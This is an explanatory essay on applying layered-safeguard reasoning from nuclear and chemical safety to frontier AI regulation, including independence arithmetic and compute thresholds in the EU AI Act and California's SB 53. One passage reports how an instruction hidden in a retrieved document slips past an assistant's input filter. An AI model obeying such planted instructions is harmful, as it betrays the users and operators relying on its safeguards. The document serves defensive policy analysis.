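# Defence in depth in AI safety regulation through thresholds, capability limits and licensing

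## What defence in depth means and how it reached AI policy

Defence in depth means protecting against a serious accident with several different safeguards, so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. Nuclear engineers gave the idea its best-known form. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have applied it to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In regulation, it gives authorities several separate chances to prevent or contain a disaster, through rules that determine which developers the law covers, limits on what their systems may be able to do, permission that developers must obtain in advance, and powers to intervene once prevention has failed.

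A Cold War accident shows both why people want several safeguards and how little protection several can give. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out of it. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) describes in *The final switch* what happened to one of them. A pin blocked the bomb's internal generator and would come out only if pulled horizontally. The crew would normally do this with a cord from the cockpit, but the twisting of the aircraft pulled the pin out. The generator supplied power as the bomb dropped away, the pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, the timer ran, and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The weapon, of about four megatons, did not go off because the crew had never moved the ready-safe switch in the cockpit off "safe".

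Parker Jones, a weapons-safety expert at Sandia National Laboratories, later counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts. The fourth was a type of switch that Sandia's own engineers knew had operated by accident in some thirty incidents. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the crash turned the same switch on the second Goldsboro bomb to "armed", though the shock also wrecked the contacts needed for a detonation. Three years before the crash, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had described the risk of an accidental explosion as negligible, pointing among other things to the four separate mechanisms that had to operate first. They had counted correctly, but the number of mechanisms did not indicate what a single break-up in mid-air could do to several of them together.

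A layer is a safeguard that can stop or reduce harm even when another has failed. The ready-safe switch in the accident was one. The first bomb's three other devices gave much less protection than three separate layers would have, because the same event defeated them all. They were not independent. Layers are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Engineers call the loss of several layers to one shared weakness or event a common-cause failure. In 2011, for example, the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant knocked out several power supplies at once.

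The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American civil reactors, defines defence in depth in its glossary entry *Defense in depth* as several independent layers, some of them backups, that compensate for human error and equipment failure. The plant should never depend on one layer alone, "no matter how robust" that layer is. The NRC (2016) explained on its public blog that this is because planners try to foresee every conceivable accident, but something they did not foresee may still happen, or an event they did foresee may take an unexpected course.

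Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that people in the nuclear field have not used or defined "defence in depth" consistently. Some agencies count two layers, prevention and mitigation, while others count five.

### The five levels of reactor safety

The five-level version comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Early reactor designers worked with three levels. Studies of severe accidents and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led the industry to plan for a badly damaged reactor core and for emergencies outside the plant. INSAG set out the five levels in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

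| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Built-in safety systems; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions, stop an accident from progressing and limit its consequences | Extra measures; accident management |
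| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response |

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. The advisory group put prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once it leaves its normal state, so measures that act late are usually less effective than those that keep it from leaving that state. Off-site plans stay in place however good the earlier levels look.

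The group also attached conditions that people tend to forget when they borrow the idea. The levels should be independent of one another. Having several levels does not justify running a plant while one is missing, and operators may not use accident management to excuse poor design at an earlier level. In AI, that last condition would bar a government from accepting a weak safety review because it could order a shutdown later. Where independent levels are not feasible, as with the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, the group asked for extra precautions in inspection and the choice of materials and site, and for wider safety margins. The five levels are still in use, and the method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is organised around them.

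Most people now picture defence in depth using the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason of the University of Manchester published in 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and each weakness in it is a hole that keeps changing in size and position. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's error, and others are latent, such as a confusing label that does no harm for months until somebody in a hurry picks up the wrong bottle. A hazard gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. The model shows why imperfect defences are worth stacking. It fits Goldsboro less well, because one event there defeated several defences together, and a reader who thinks of the holes as scattered at random will miss that case.

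The term has two other common meanings. For the French and German armies of the First World War, according to the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, it meant a deep system of trenches and strong points for stopping a breakthrough. In computer security, a standard reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* defines it as layers of protective measures that should at least delay an attacker they cannot keep out.

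### From reactors to AI

An early and detailed attempt to apply defence in depth to AI policy came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) also uses Goldsboro as its example, and identifies three features shared by fields that rely on layered defence. Failure causes great loss of life or money, so heavy spending on prevention makes sense. The systems are complex, with many interacting parts, so strengthening the first line of defence leaves other routes to disaster open. The hazards are uncertain in likelihood, size and effect on the system, so spare protection is worth having. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues thought AI systems already had the second and third features, and expected the first to follow as models improved.

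They did not think that anyone could copy reactor practice over to AI. Defence in depth appeals in nuclear power partly because operators can return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. Engineers can also estimate how often reactor hardware fails, whereas software tends to fail through faults in the system as a whole. A second copy of a faulty program doesn't help in the way a spare pump does when the first wears out, because the copy has the same fault. Reactors also come in a few well-studied designs, and their accidents usually follow the same course, from a melting core to the spread of radioactive material, while AI systems have many possible designs and many ways to go wrong.

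The missing safe state is probably the most serious of these for a regulator. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. But once it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, there is no practical way to take them back, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out. An emergency order to the developer would then come too late, so safety depends mainly on what was done before release.

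Ee and colleagues looked instead to cybersecurity, where systems change quickly and determined adversaries search for new weaknesses. Practitioners have never settled on one scheme of layers, which the researchers thought was sensible in an unsettled field. They proposed three ways for developers and policymakers to look for gaps: by the safety functions an organisation must perform, by the stages of a model's life, and by the methods attackers use. They applied the first two to leading AI companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 and found that the companies could do more on internal governance, pre-deployment review tied to the results of risk assessment, and monitoring and incident response after deployment, which are close to the kinds of measures a law might require.

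The principle gained a much more official platform in January 2025 with the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The report called defence in depth helpful and explained it through infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes, but together they cut the risk of infection substantially. For AI, the report described controls well outside the model, such as those on training data or on the equipment and chemicals an attacker would need to make a weapon. It also warned that such methods are "unlikely to be sufficient on their own", because they deal with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use but are not generally enough for more complex systemic risks.

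The warning is about the scope of layered defences and does not imply that they fail at their intended job. A filter or a licence can block an identifiable dangerous act, such as giving a would-be attacker a recipe for a pathogen. But labour market disruption and the dependence of whole sectors on a few AI companies build up from millions of lawful uses, with no single moment at which a barrier could stop them.

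The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update (November 2025) described developers as adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring. It also reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which explains why developers would use several layers.

The 2026 edition keeps the principle but states its limit more mildly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that defence in depth "may play less of a role" in managing systemic risks. They describe a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures and illustrate it with a Swiss cheese diagram, claiming in the caption that layering flawed techniques gives "much stronger protection". The harm a failure could cause, which Ee and colleagues had expected to grow, was by then a practical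 worry. In 2025, several companies had released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The edition does not measure how much layering helps in AI. Its main illustration is still the one from public health, and Bengio and colleagues list the real-world effectiveness of safeguards among the gaps in the evidence. The case for the principle in AI policy therefore rests, so far, on reasoning and on the record of other fields.

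### Layers inside a company and layers of regulation

Much of what people call defence in depth in AI happens inside one company. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type and what the model writes, and monitors use for signs of misuse. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* analyses such techniques and argues that combining them can greatly reduce the probability of failure, provided that they do not all fail at the same time.

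A regulator adds a further layer of defence only if it can stop or reduce harm after the company has got it wrong. To do that, it needs information that the company did not select and the power to say no. Inside the company, the same managers choose all the filters, set how strict they are, and decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. If commercial pressure distorts their judgement, it weakens all of those safeguards. Nuclear safety experts have similarly extended defence in depth from equipment to institutions. In a 2017 IAEA publication, the same advisory group that described the five levels named a strong operator, a strong regulator and strong stakeholders as the three parts of an institutional defence in depth.

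By that standard, the outer layers for AI were thin at the start of 2026. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, and no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Most of those frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company undertakes to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act had begun to turn some company practices into legal duties, but too recently for anyone to assess the results. Where a law requires a developer to follow its own commitments, the legal layer and the company's safeguards both depend on the company's tests, so an error in those tests weakens both.

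Three tools do most of the work in proposals for regulating frontier models, and each has a gap that the other two could fill.

A threshold is a measured value above which a legal duty applies. One example is an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Licensing every developer would overwhelm a regulator, and tests of a model's abilities come late, so the regulator can use a threshold to identify the few models that need scrutiny while there is still time to examine them.

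A capability limit is a rule that forbids a kind or level of ability, or caps how far or how fast ability may grow. It guards against dangerous systems that a compute threshold misses. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called such thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk. A capability limit also prevents a licensing official from approving a system that nobody should build.

A licence is official permission that an organisation needs before it may train, use or release a covered model. Thresholds and limits both depend on somebody measuring honestly and stopping when the result is unwelcome. Under licensing, an outside examiner decides whether the developer may proceed, and the developer must wait for that decision.

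## How much protection extra layers add

When safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. This is called the product rule. If each safeguard misses one dangerous event in ten, two will both miss one event in a hundred, and three will all miss one in a thousand.

chance that all fail = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the chance that one layer fails to stop a danger that reaches it. Under the rule, mediocre parts can make a strong system, which is why a count of safeguards can sound reassuring. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls results of this kind "little more than mathematical curiosities", because engineers can rarely, and probably never, justify assuming complete independence.

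If the second layer is more likely to fail when the first has failed, the product rule underestimates how often both fail. If each layer misses one event in ten overall, but the second misses half of the events that got past the first, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one in twenty. An extra layer therefore adds protection only by catching events that the other layers miss, and its overall miss rate may be a poor guide to how many of those it catches.

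### How chemical plants count layers

In the 1990s, chemical engineers turned the product rule into a working method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause will arise, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose a petrol tank would overfill once in ten years if nobody intervened. An operator should respond to an alarm but fails to act correctly one time in ten, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives as the typical assumption for a well-designed system. If the operator fails, an automatic shutdown should prevent the overflow, but it fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or about once in ten thousand years. The analyst adds up the results for every cause and compares the total with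 the frequency the company will tolerate. If the total is too high, the plant needs another layer. The method gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis*.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is easy, and most of the argument is about which safeguards may be counted. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives three tests for a safeguard. It must be independent of the cause of the accident and of every other layer. It must be effective by itself, meaning it must "detect – think – do" without help from another safeguard. And the company must have documents that prove both.

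Many sensible precautions fail these tests. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Process Safety Leadership Group assessed possible layers in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A gas detector is only part of a layer, because someone must also be able to stop the overflow before the vapour ignites, without closing a valve that belongs to another layer. An evacuation plan depends on the detector that triggers it, so the group preferred to treat the two as one layer. Where one factor works only if another does, the analyst may claim the reduction in risk only once. Occasional, unscheduled patrols receive no credit. The group also pointed out that an emergency response could contribute to an explosion, because emergency vehicles and switchgear might ignite the vapour cloud.

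Shared instruments are a frequent reason for refusing to credit an extra layer. Chambers describes an operator who is supposed to be an extra layer but watches the same sensor that the ordinary control system uses. If the sensor sticks, the control system keeps filling the tank and the operator sees nothing wrong. HSE would not accept that operator as a separate layer. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes a similar rule from the international standard for safety systems. Under this rule, a safety system may not share a device with the control system if the device's failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

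AI regulation has close equivalents. A duty to report test results helps detect danger but stops it only if an official reads the reports and has the power to act on them. A licensing official who sees only the developer's own evaluations is much like the operator watching the control system's sensor.

### A floor that more layers cannot lower

When engineers cannot rule out a shared cause, they often put a number on it. The usual tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps still the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share b comes from a common cause that disables every layer at once, and the rest strikes each layer independently. For n layers that each fail with chance q:

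chance that all fail ≈ [(1 − b) × q]ⁿ + b × q

Suppose each layer has a 0.1 chance of failing (q = 0.1), and a tenth of that chance comes from a cause that makes all the layers fail together (b = 0.1). The shared part is then 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09. The chance that three layers all fail is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.01, or about 0.011. Treating the layers as fully independent and multiplying their failure chances would give 0.001.

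| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The second layer adds a lot of protection and the third adds a little. After that, more layers of the same kind add almost none, because the figure cannot fall below b × q = 0.01 unless the shared part is made smaller.

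A share of one tenth is near the low end of the range Littlewood cites from hardware data, which put b between 0.07 and 0.4. If b is 0.4, the floor rises to 0.04, so three layers that each miss one event in ten do no better than a single layer that misses one in twenty-five.

Engineers choose b using expert judgement, field data or checklists of what the layers have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen's list includes shared design, staff, procedures, software and location. One checklist from 1987 converts scores for factors such as separation, similarity and training into a value of b between 0.3 at worst and 0.001 at best. That is a very wide range to settle by expert scoring, and critics of a later checklist from a major safety standard have called its scores arbitrary.

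The model is crude in other ways. In the model, a common cause always defeats every layer, though a real one may leave some working. The model also has shared failures becoming rarer in proportion as each layer improves, which Littlewood doubts is safe to assume. Shared faults may differ in kind from the faults peculiar to one layer, so a company could improve each layer separately without reducing the shared weakness, and the floor would stay the same.

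### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

A common cause can be a shared mistake as well as a flood or a power cut. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* showed that people who have never met can make the same error. They were testing a method for making software reliable in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The Airbus A310 already used a two-version form of this method to control its slats and flaps. The method's advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

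Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted 27 programs, each of which had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and checked the answers against a carefully tested reference program.

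Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been roughly 125 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

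About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Several checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment, or shared teaching, since the common faults they had analysed appeared at both universities. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves the common ones behind. If so, a layer that has passed many checks may share an unusually large proportion of its remaining faults with the other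 layers.

Advocates of N-version programming objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The experiment had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. The question has become current again because language models have made extra versions easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

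### Why different methods do better than separate teams

The theory that explains these results is that some dangerous AI models are harder to recognise than others. If half are easy and half are hard, a reviewer who misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones misses 10% overall. A second reviewer, working separately but in the same way, has the same miss rates. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But both reviewers miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the easy models and 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324 of the hard ones, which averages to 0.0164. They fail together about two-thirds more often than independence would imply, even though neither copied the other and no single event disabled both. This happens because a model the first reviewer missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the second reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

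For two layers that work in the same way, the chance that both fail equals what it would be if their failures were independent, plus the variance in difficulty across cases, where difficulty is the chance that a layer fails on a given case. Variance is never negative, so such layers can protect no better than independent ones, and they match them only if every case is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the two methods differ. Suppose the second reviewer uses a technique that misses 18% of the models the first finds easy and only 2% of those the first finds hard. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but the chance that both miss is 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036 for either kind of model, about a third of the 0.01 expected if their misses were independent. The formula now has the covariance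 between the two methods in place of the variance. The covariance measures whether the methods tend to miss the same cases, and it can be negative, which makes a joint miss less likely than it would be under independence.

That result is possible in theory, but Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice, since some cases are hard whatever the method. He still showed that, other things being equal, two deliberately different methods do no worse than two copies of one method. For a regulator, this favours a second layer that uses different evidence over a second opinion on the same evidence. An inspector who interviews staff and reads internal messages may be worse than a testing laboratory at finding dangerous models, but a regulator that already has one laboratory may still gain more from adding the inspector than from adding a second laboratory.

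A layer can also miss a whole class of danger, even if it performs well on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) works through an example with assumed figures for a company's AI assistant. When a user types an instruction to break the rules, the model's own training, an input filter and an output filter together let 6% of attempts through. When the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant retrieves, the same three safeguards let 42% through, mainly because the document never passes through the input filter. Adding a separate model, which has no permissions, to read such documents reduces that to 4.2%.

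### A threshold in front of the other layers

Layers of regulation raise a further problem because one layer often determines whether the others apply at all. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that a threshold has a 0.2 probability of missing a dangerous model because the model falls below it, a capability test has a 0.3 probability of missing the model, and a licence review has a 0.2 probability.

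If all three layers act separately on every model and fail independently, the chance that a dangerous model gets past all of them is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or about one in eighty. This calculation is right only if crossing the threshold is enough by itself to stop a model, as it would be under a flat ban on every model above the threshold.

A threshold that decides who is covered works differently. It stops nothing, and only sends a model on to the test and the review. A dangerous model below the line meets neither of them. Of every 100 dangerous models, 20 go straight through. The other 80 face the test and the review, which together miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of them, or about five. The total is:

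0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.248

About 25% of dangerous models now get through, roughly twenty times as many as the product rule suggested, though no layer has become less effective. Even with a perfect test and a perfect review, 20% would still get through.

This kind of threshold only detects which models should go on to the test and the review, so it does not count as a layer by the chemical engineers' tests. It adds no protection of its own. If the regulator could test and review every model equally well without a threshold, only 0.06 of dangerous models would slip through. A threshold is useful because officials who had to examine thousands of harmless models might examine the dangerous ones badly.

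By the same arithmetic, improving the threshold lowers the total miss rate more than improving the test and the review. Halving the miss rates of both the test and the review lowers the total only from 0.248 to 0.212, while halving the threshold's miss rate lowers it to 0.154. Suppose instead that the law adds a second trigger, based on something other than the first, which independently misses a fifth of dangerous models. If either trigger is enough to bring a model under the law, only 0.04 of dangerous models escape coverage and the total falls to about 0.098.

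Which side of the threshold a new layer applies to matters just as much. A safeguard that catches half of whatever reaches it lowers the total from 0.248 to 0.224 if it applies only to covered models. If it applies to every developer and works equally well on covered and uncovered models, it halves the total to 0.124.

### What the figures can and cannot settle

Nobody can estimate such numbers for AI with much confidence. To confirm the figure of 0.012 by experience, an agency would have to put about 250 dangerous models through its system without a single miss before it could be 95% sure that the true rate was no higher. No country will license that many, and no one would want to run the trial. Tests on models that developers have deliberately made dangerous could supply more cases, but the results would carry over only if real dangers resembled the planted ones.

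Measuring the dependence between layers is harder still, because joint failures are rarer than single ones. Knight and Leveson needed a million tests to study it, even with a small program whose right answers were known. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates. Nuclear regulators have decades of records on pumps and valves, yet NRC staff have discussed revising how they model common-cause failures because the uncertainties could lead them to overestimate the risk in some cases. Chambers considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems because their failures depend too much on one another. LOPA also needs a list of causes, and Ee and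 colleagues point out that the risks of general-purpose AI are difficult to identify in full. People trying to get round the rules make matters worse, since they will look for the case that every layer misses.

The arithmetic is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting disasters. Darapaneni and colleagues defend it because it identifies which attacks face only one control and which face none, and a regulator can find that out without precise probabilities. Some conclusions also hold however dependent the layers are on one another. In the illustration, suppose that the test and the review keep their separate miss rates of 0.3 and 0.2, but the overlap between their mistakes is unknown. If they never miss the same model, the system's overall miss rate is 0.2. If the test misses every model that the review misses, the overall rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The true rate must be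 between these two figures, so the 0.012 that comes from multiplying all three layers' miss rates is too low.

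## Thresholds that decide who is covered

The best-known laws on frontier models place extra duties on developers when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets it ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Most of the requirements in these laws apply only to models above the threshold.

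### How a developer finds out whether it is covered

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

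6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is above the European threshold and at about a third of the Californian one. An inspector could check the compute figure against the hardware. If the developer used 16,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take about 65 days, and rental invoices or power records should roughly match that.

A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can know in advance whether the model will cross the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission then treats the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades it otherwise. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

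The National Law Review describes two thresholds in SB 53. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must then publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The most demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company must meet both tests to count as large, so high revenue alone does not make it subject to these duties.

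Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its total would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. SB 53 also counts the operations used to train a model further after the first run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Neither law counts the operations a model performs when people use it.

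### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes the fullest legal case for compute thresholds. One co-author, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, is among the best-known advocates of these thresholds. The paper argues that performance tends to rise with training compute, "with occasional surprising leaps", so a very high total identifies the models most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen yet. Training a model always requires compute, and the amount is an objective measure that a developer can estimate beforehand and an outsider can verify afterwards.

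Compute is also expensive, which keeps universities and small companies out of scope. At the chip speed assumed above, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at two dollars an hour. The final version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, also required that a model's compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold.

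Pistillo and colleagues want compute to serve only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the threshold. This is a more modest claim than their critics sometimes suppose. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter, because subjecting a harmless model to unnecessary tests is much less serious than missing a dangerous one.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against this approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere summarised her argument in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Regulators who set a compute threshold assume that more compute means more ability, and that more ability means more risk. Hooker thought both assumptions unreliable.

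Cohere disputes the first by listing other sources of ability, such as cleaner data, better model designs and improvements made after the main training run. It also points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The two models differ less in compute than in size, which weakens the comparison. Falcon's training used about 3.5 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while Llama's used about 15 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²³ operations. Llama is therefore more than twenty times smaller but used only about five times less compute. A compute threshold set between those two figures would still cover Falcon and miss the better model.

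Risk also depends on what a model has learned from, what its developer has done to make it safe, and where people use it. A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, for example, can be dangerous in that field even if it is useless in every other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for such models, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10²⁶.

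Hooker's argument is strongest against treating the threshold as a measure of danger. It is weaker against using the threshold as a filter, which only requires that most of the dangerous models fall above it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can change as methods improve.

### Three ways under the line

Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical pattern of efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. If efficiency tripled every year instead, the same reduction would take a little over two years.

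Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse. That should slow the spread of dangerous abilities to developers with very little compute. It is less reassuring for training runs just below 10²⁶ FLOP, which are already enormous.

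A second way is to train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, trained well above the California line, writes 100 billion tokens of worked answers. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²³ operations. A smaller developer then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion ordinary tokens (3 × 10²⁴ operations) and on the worked answers (another 3 × 10²²). Including the operations used to write the answers, the total is about 3.2 × 10²⁴, a third of the European line. The smaller model may be less capable than the original, but it benefits from the original's huge training run, which this total doesn't include.

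The third is computation at the time of use. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, without adding to its training compute. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic that suggest how much a model can improve after the first stage of training. After that stage, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Reinforcement learning explains some of the gap, and SB 53 would count the compute used for it, but not the compute used for the extra reasoning in use. The test settings also differed between models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

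### Claude models below California's line

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much compute the leading models used. Then, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that these totals include later training, such as reinforcement learning.

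Excluding most AI models would not by itself be a flaw in a threshold, because companies release many small, cheap models that no regulator needs to see. The problem is that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also excludes some frontier models, so SB 53's duty to publish a report on release does not apply to them.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because a single training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the backslashN thread, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶, though this is a guess. If he is right, the act covers Anthropic but excludes many of the models it sells. A rival that matched those models without crossing the threshold would have no duties under the act's rules for frontier developers, even with billions of dollars in revenue.

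Nesov also guesses that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that methods introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If he is right, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, and another modest efficiency gain would bring the total below it.

The disclosure also qualifies the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had earlier put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now believes some of them are among the models Kaplan meant. If so, his estimate for those models was at least three times too high. An inspector with access to a company's records can check the total fairly well, but a regulator who relies on public information may not know whether a model is above the threshold.

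The European threshold works better, since it covers any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. It is unclear how many Claude models fall in that range, because Anthropic said that many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. The figures do weaken an objection that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, raised on November 30, 2026 to a proposed American cutoff at the same level, 10²⁵. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷. Some of the models that advanced the frontier that year used less than ten times the cutoff, or perhaps less than the cutoff itself.

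### One number with two jobs

Sacks also worried about who else the threshold would cover. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill with the same threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California's threshold is much higher, but Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more developers could cross it as computing improves and investment continues.

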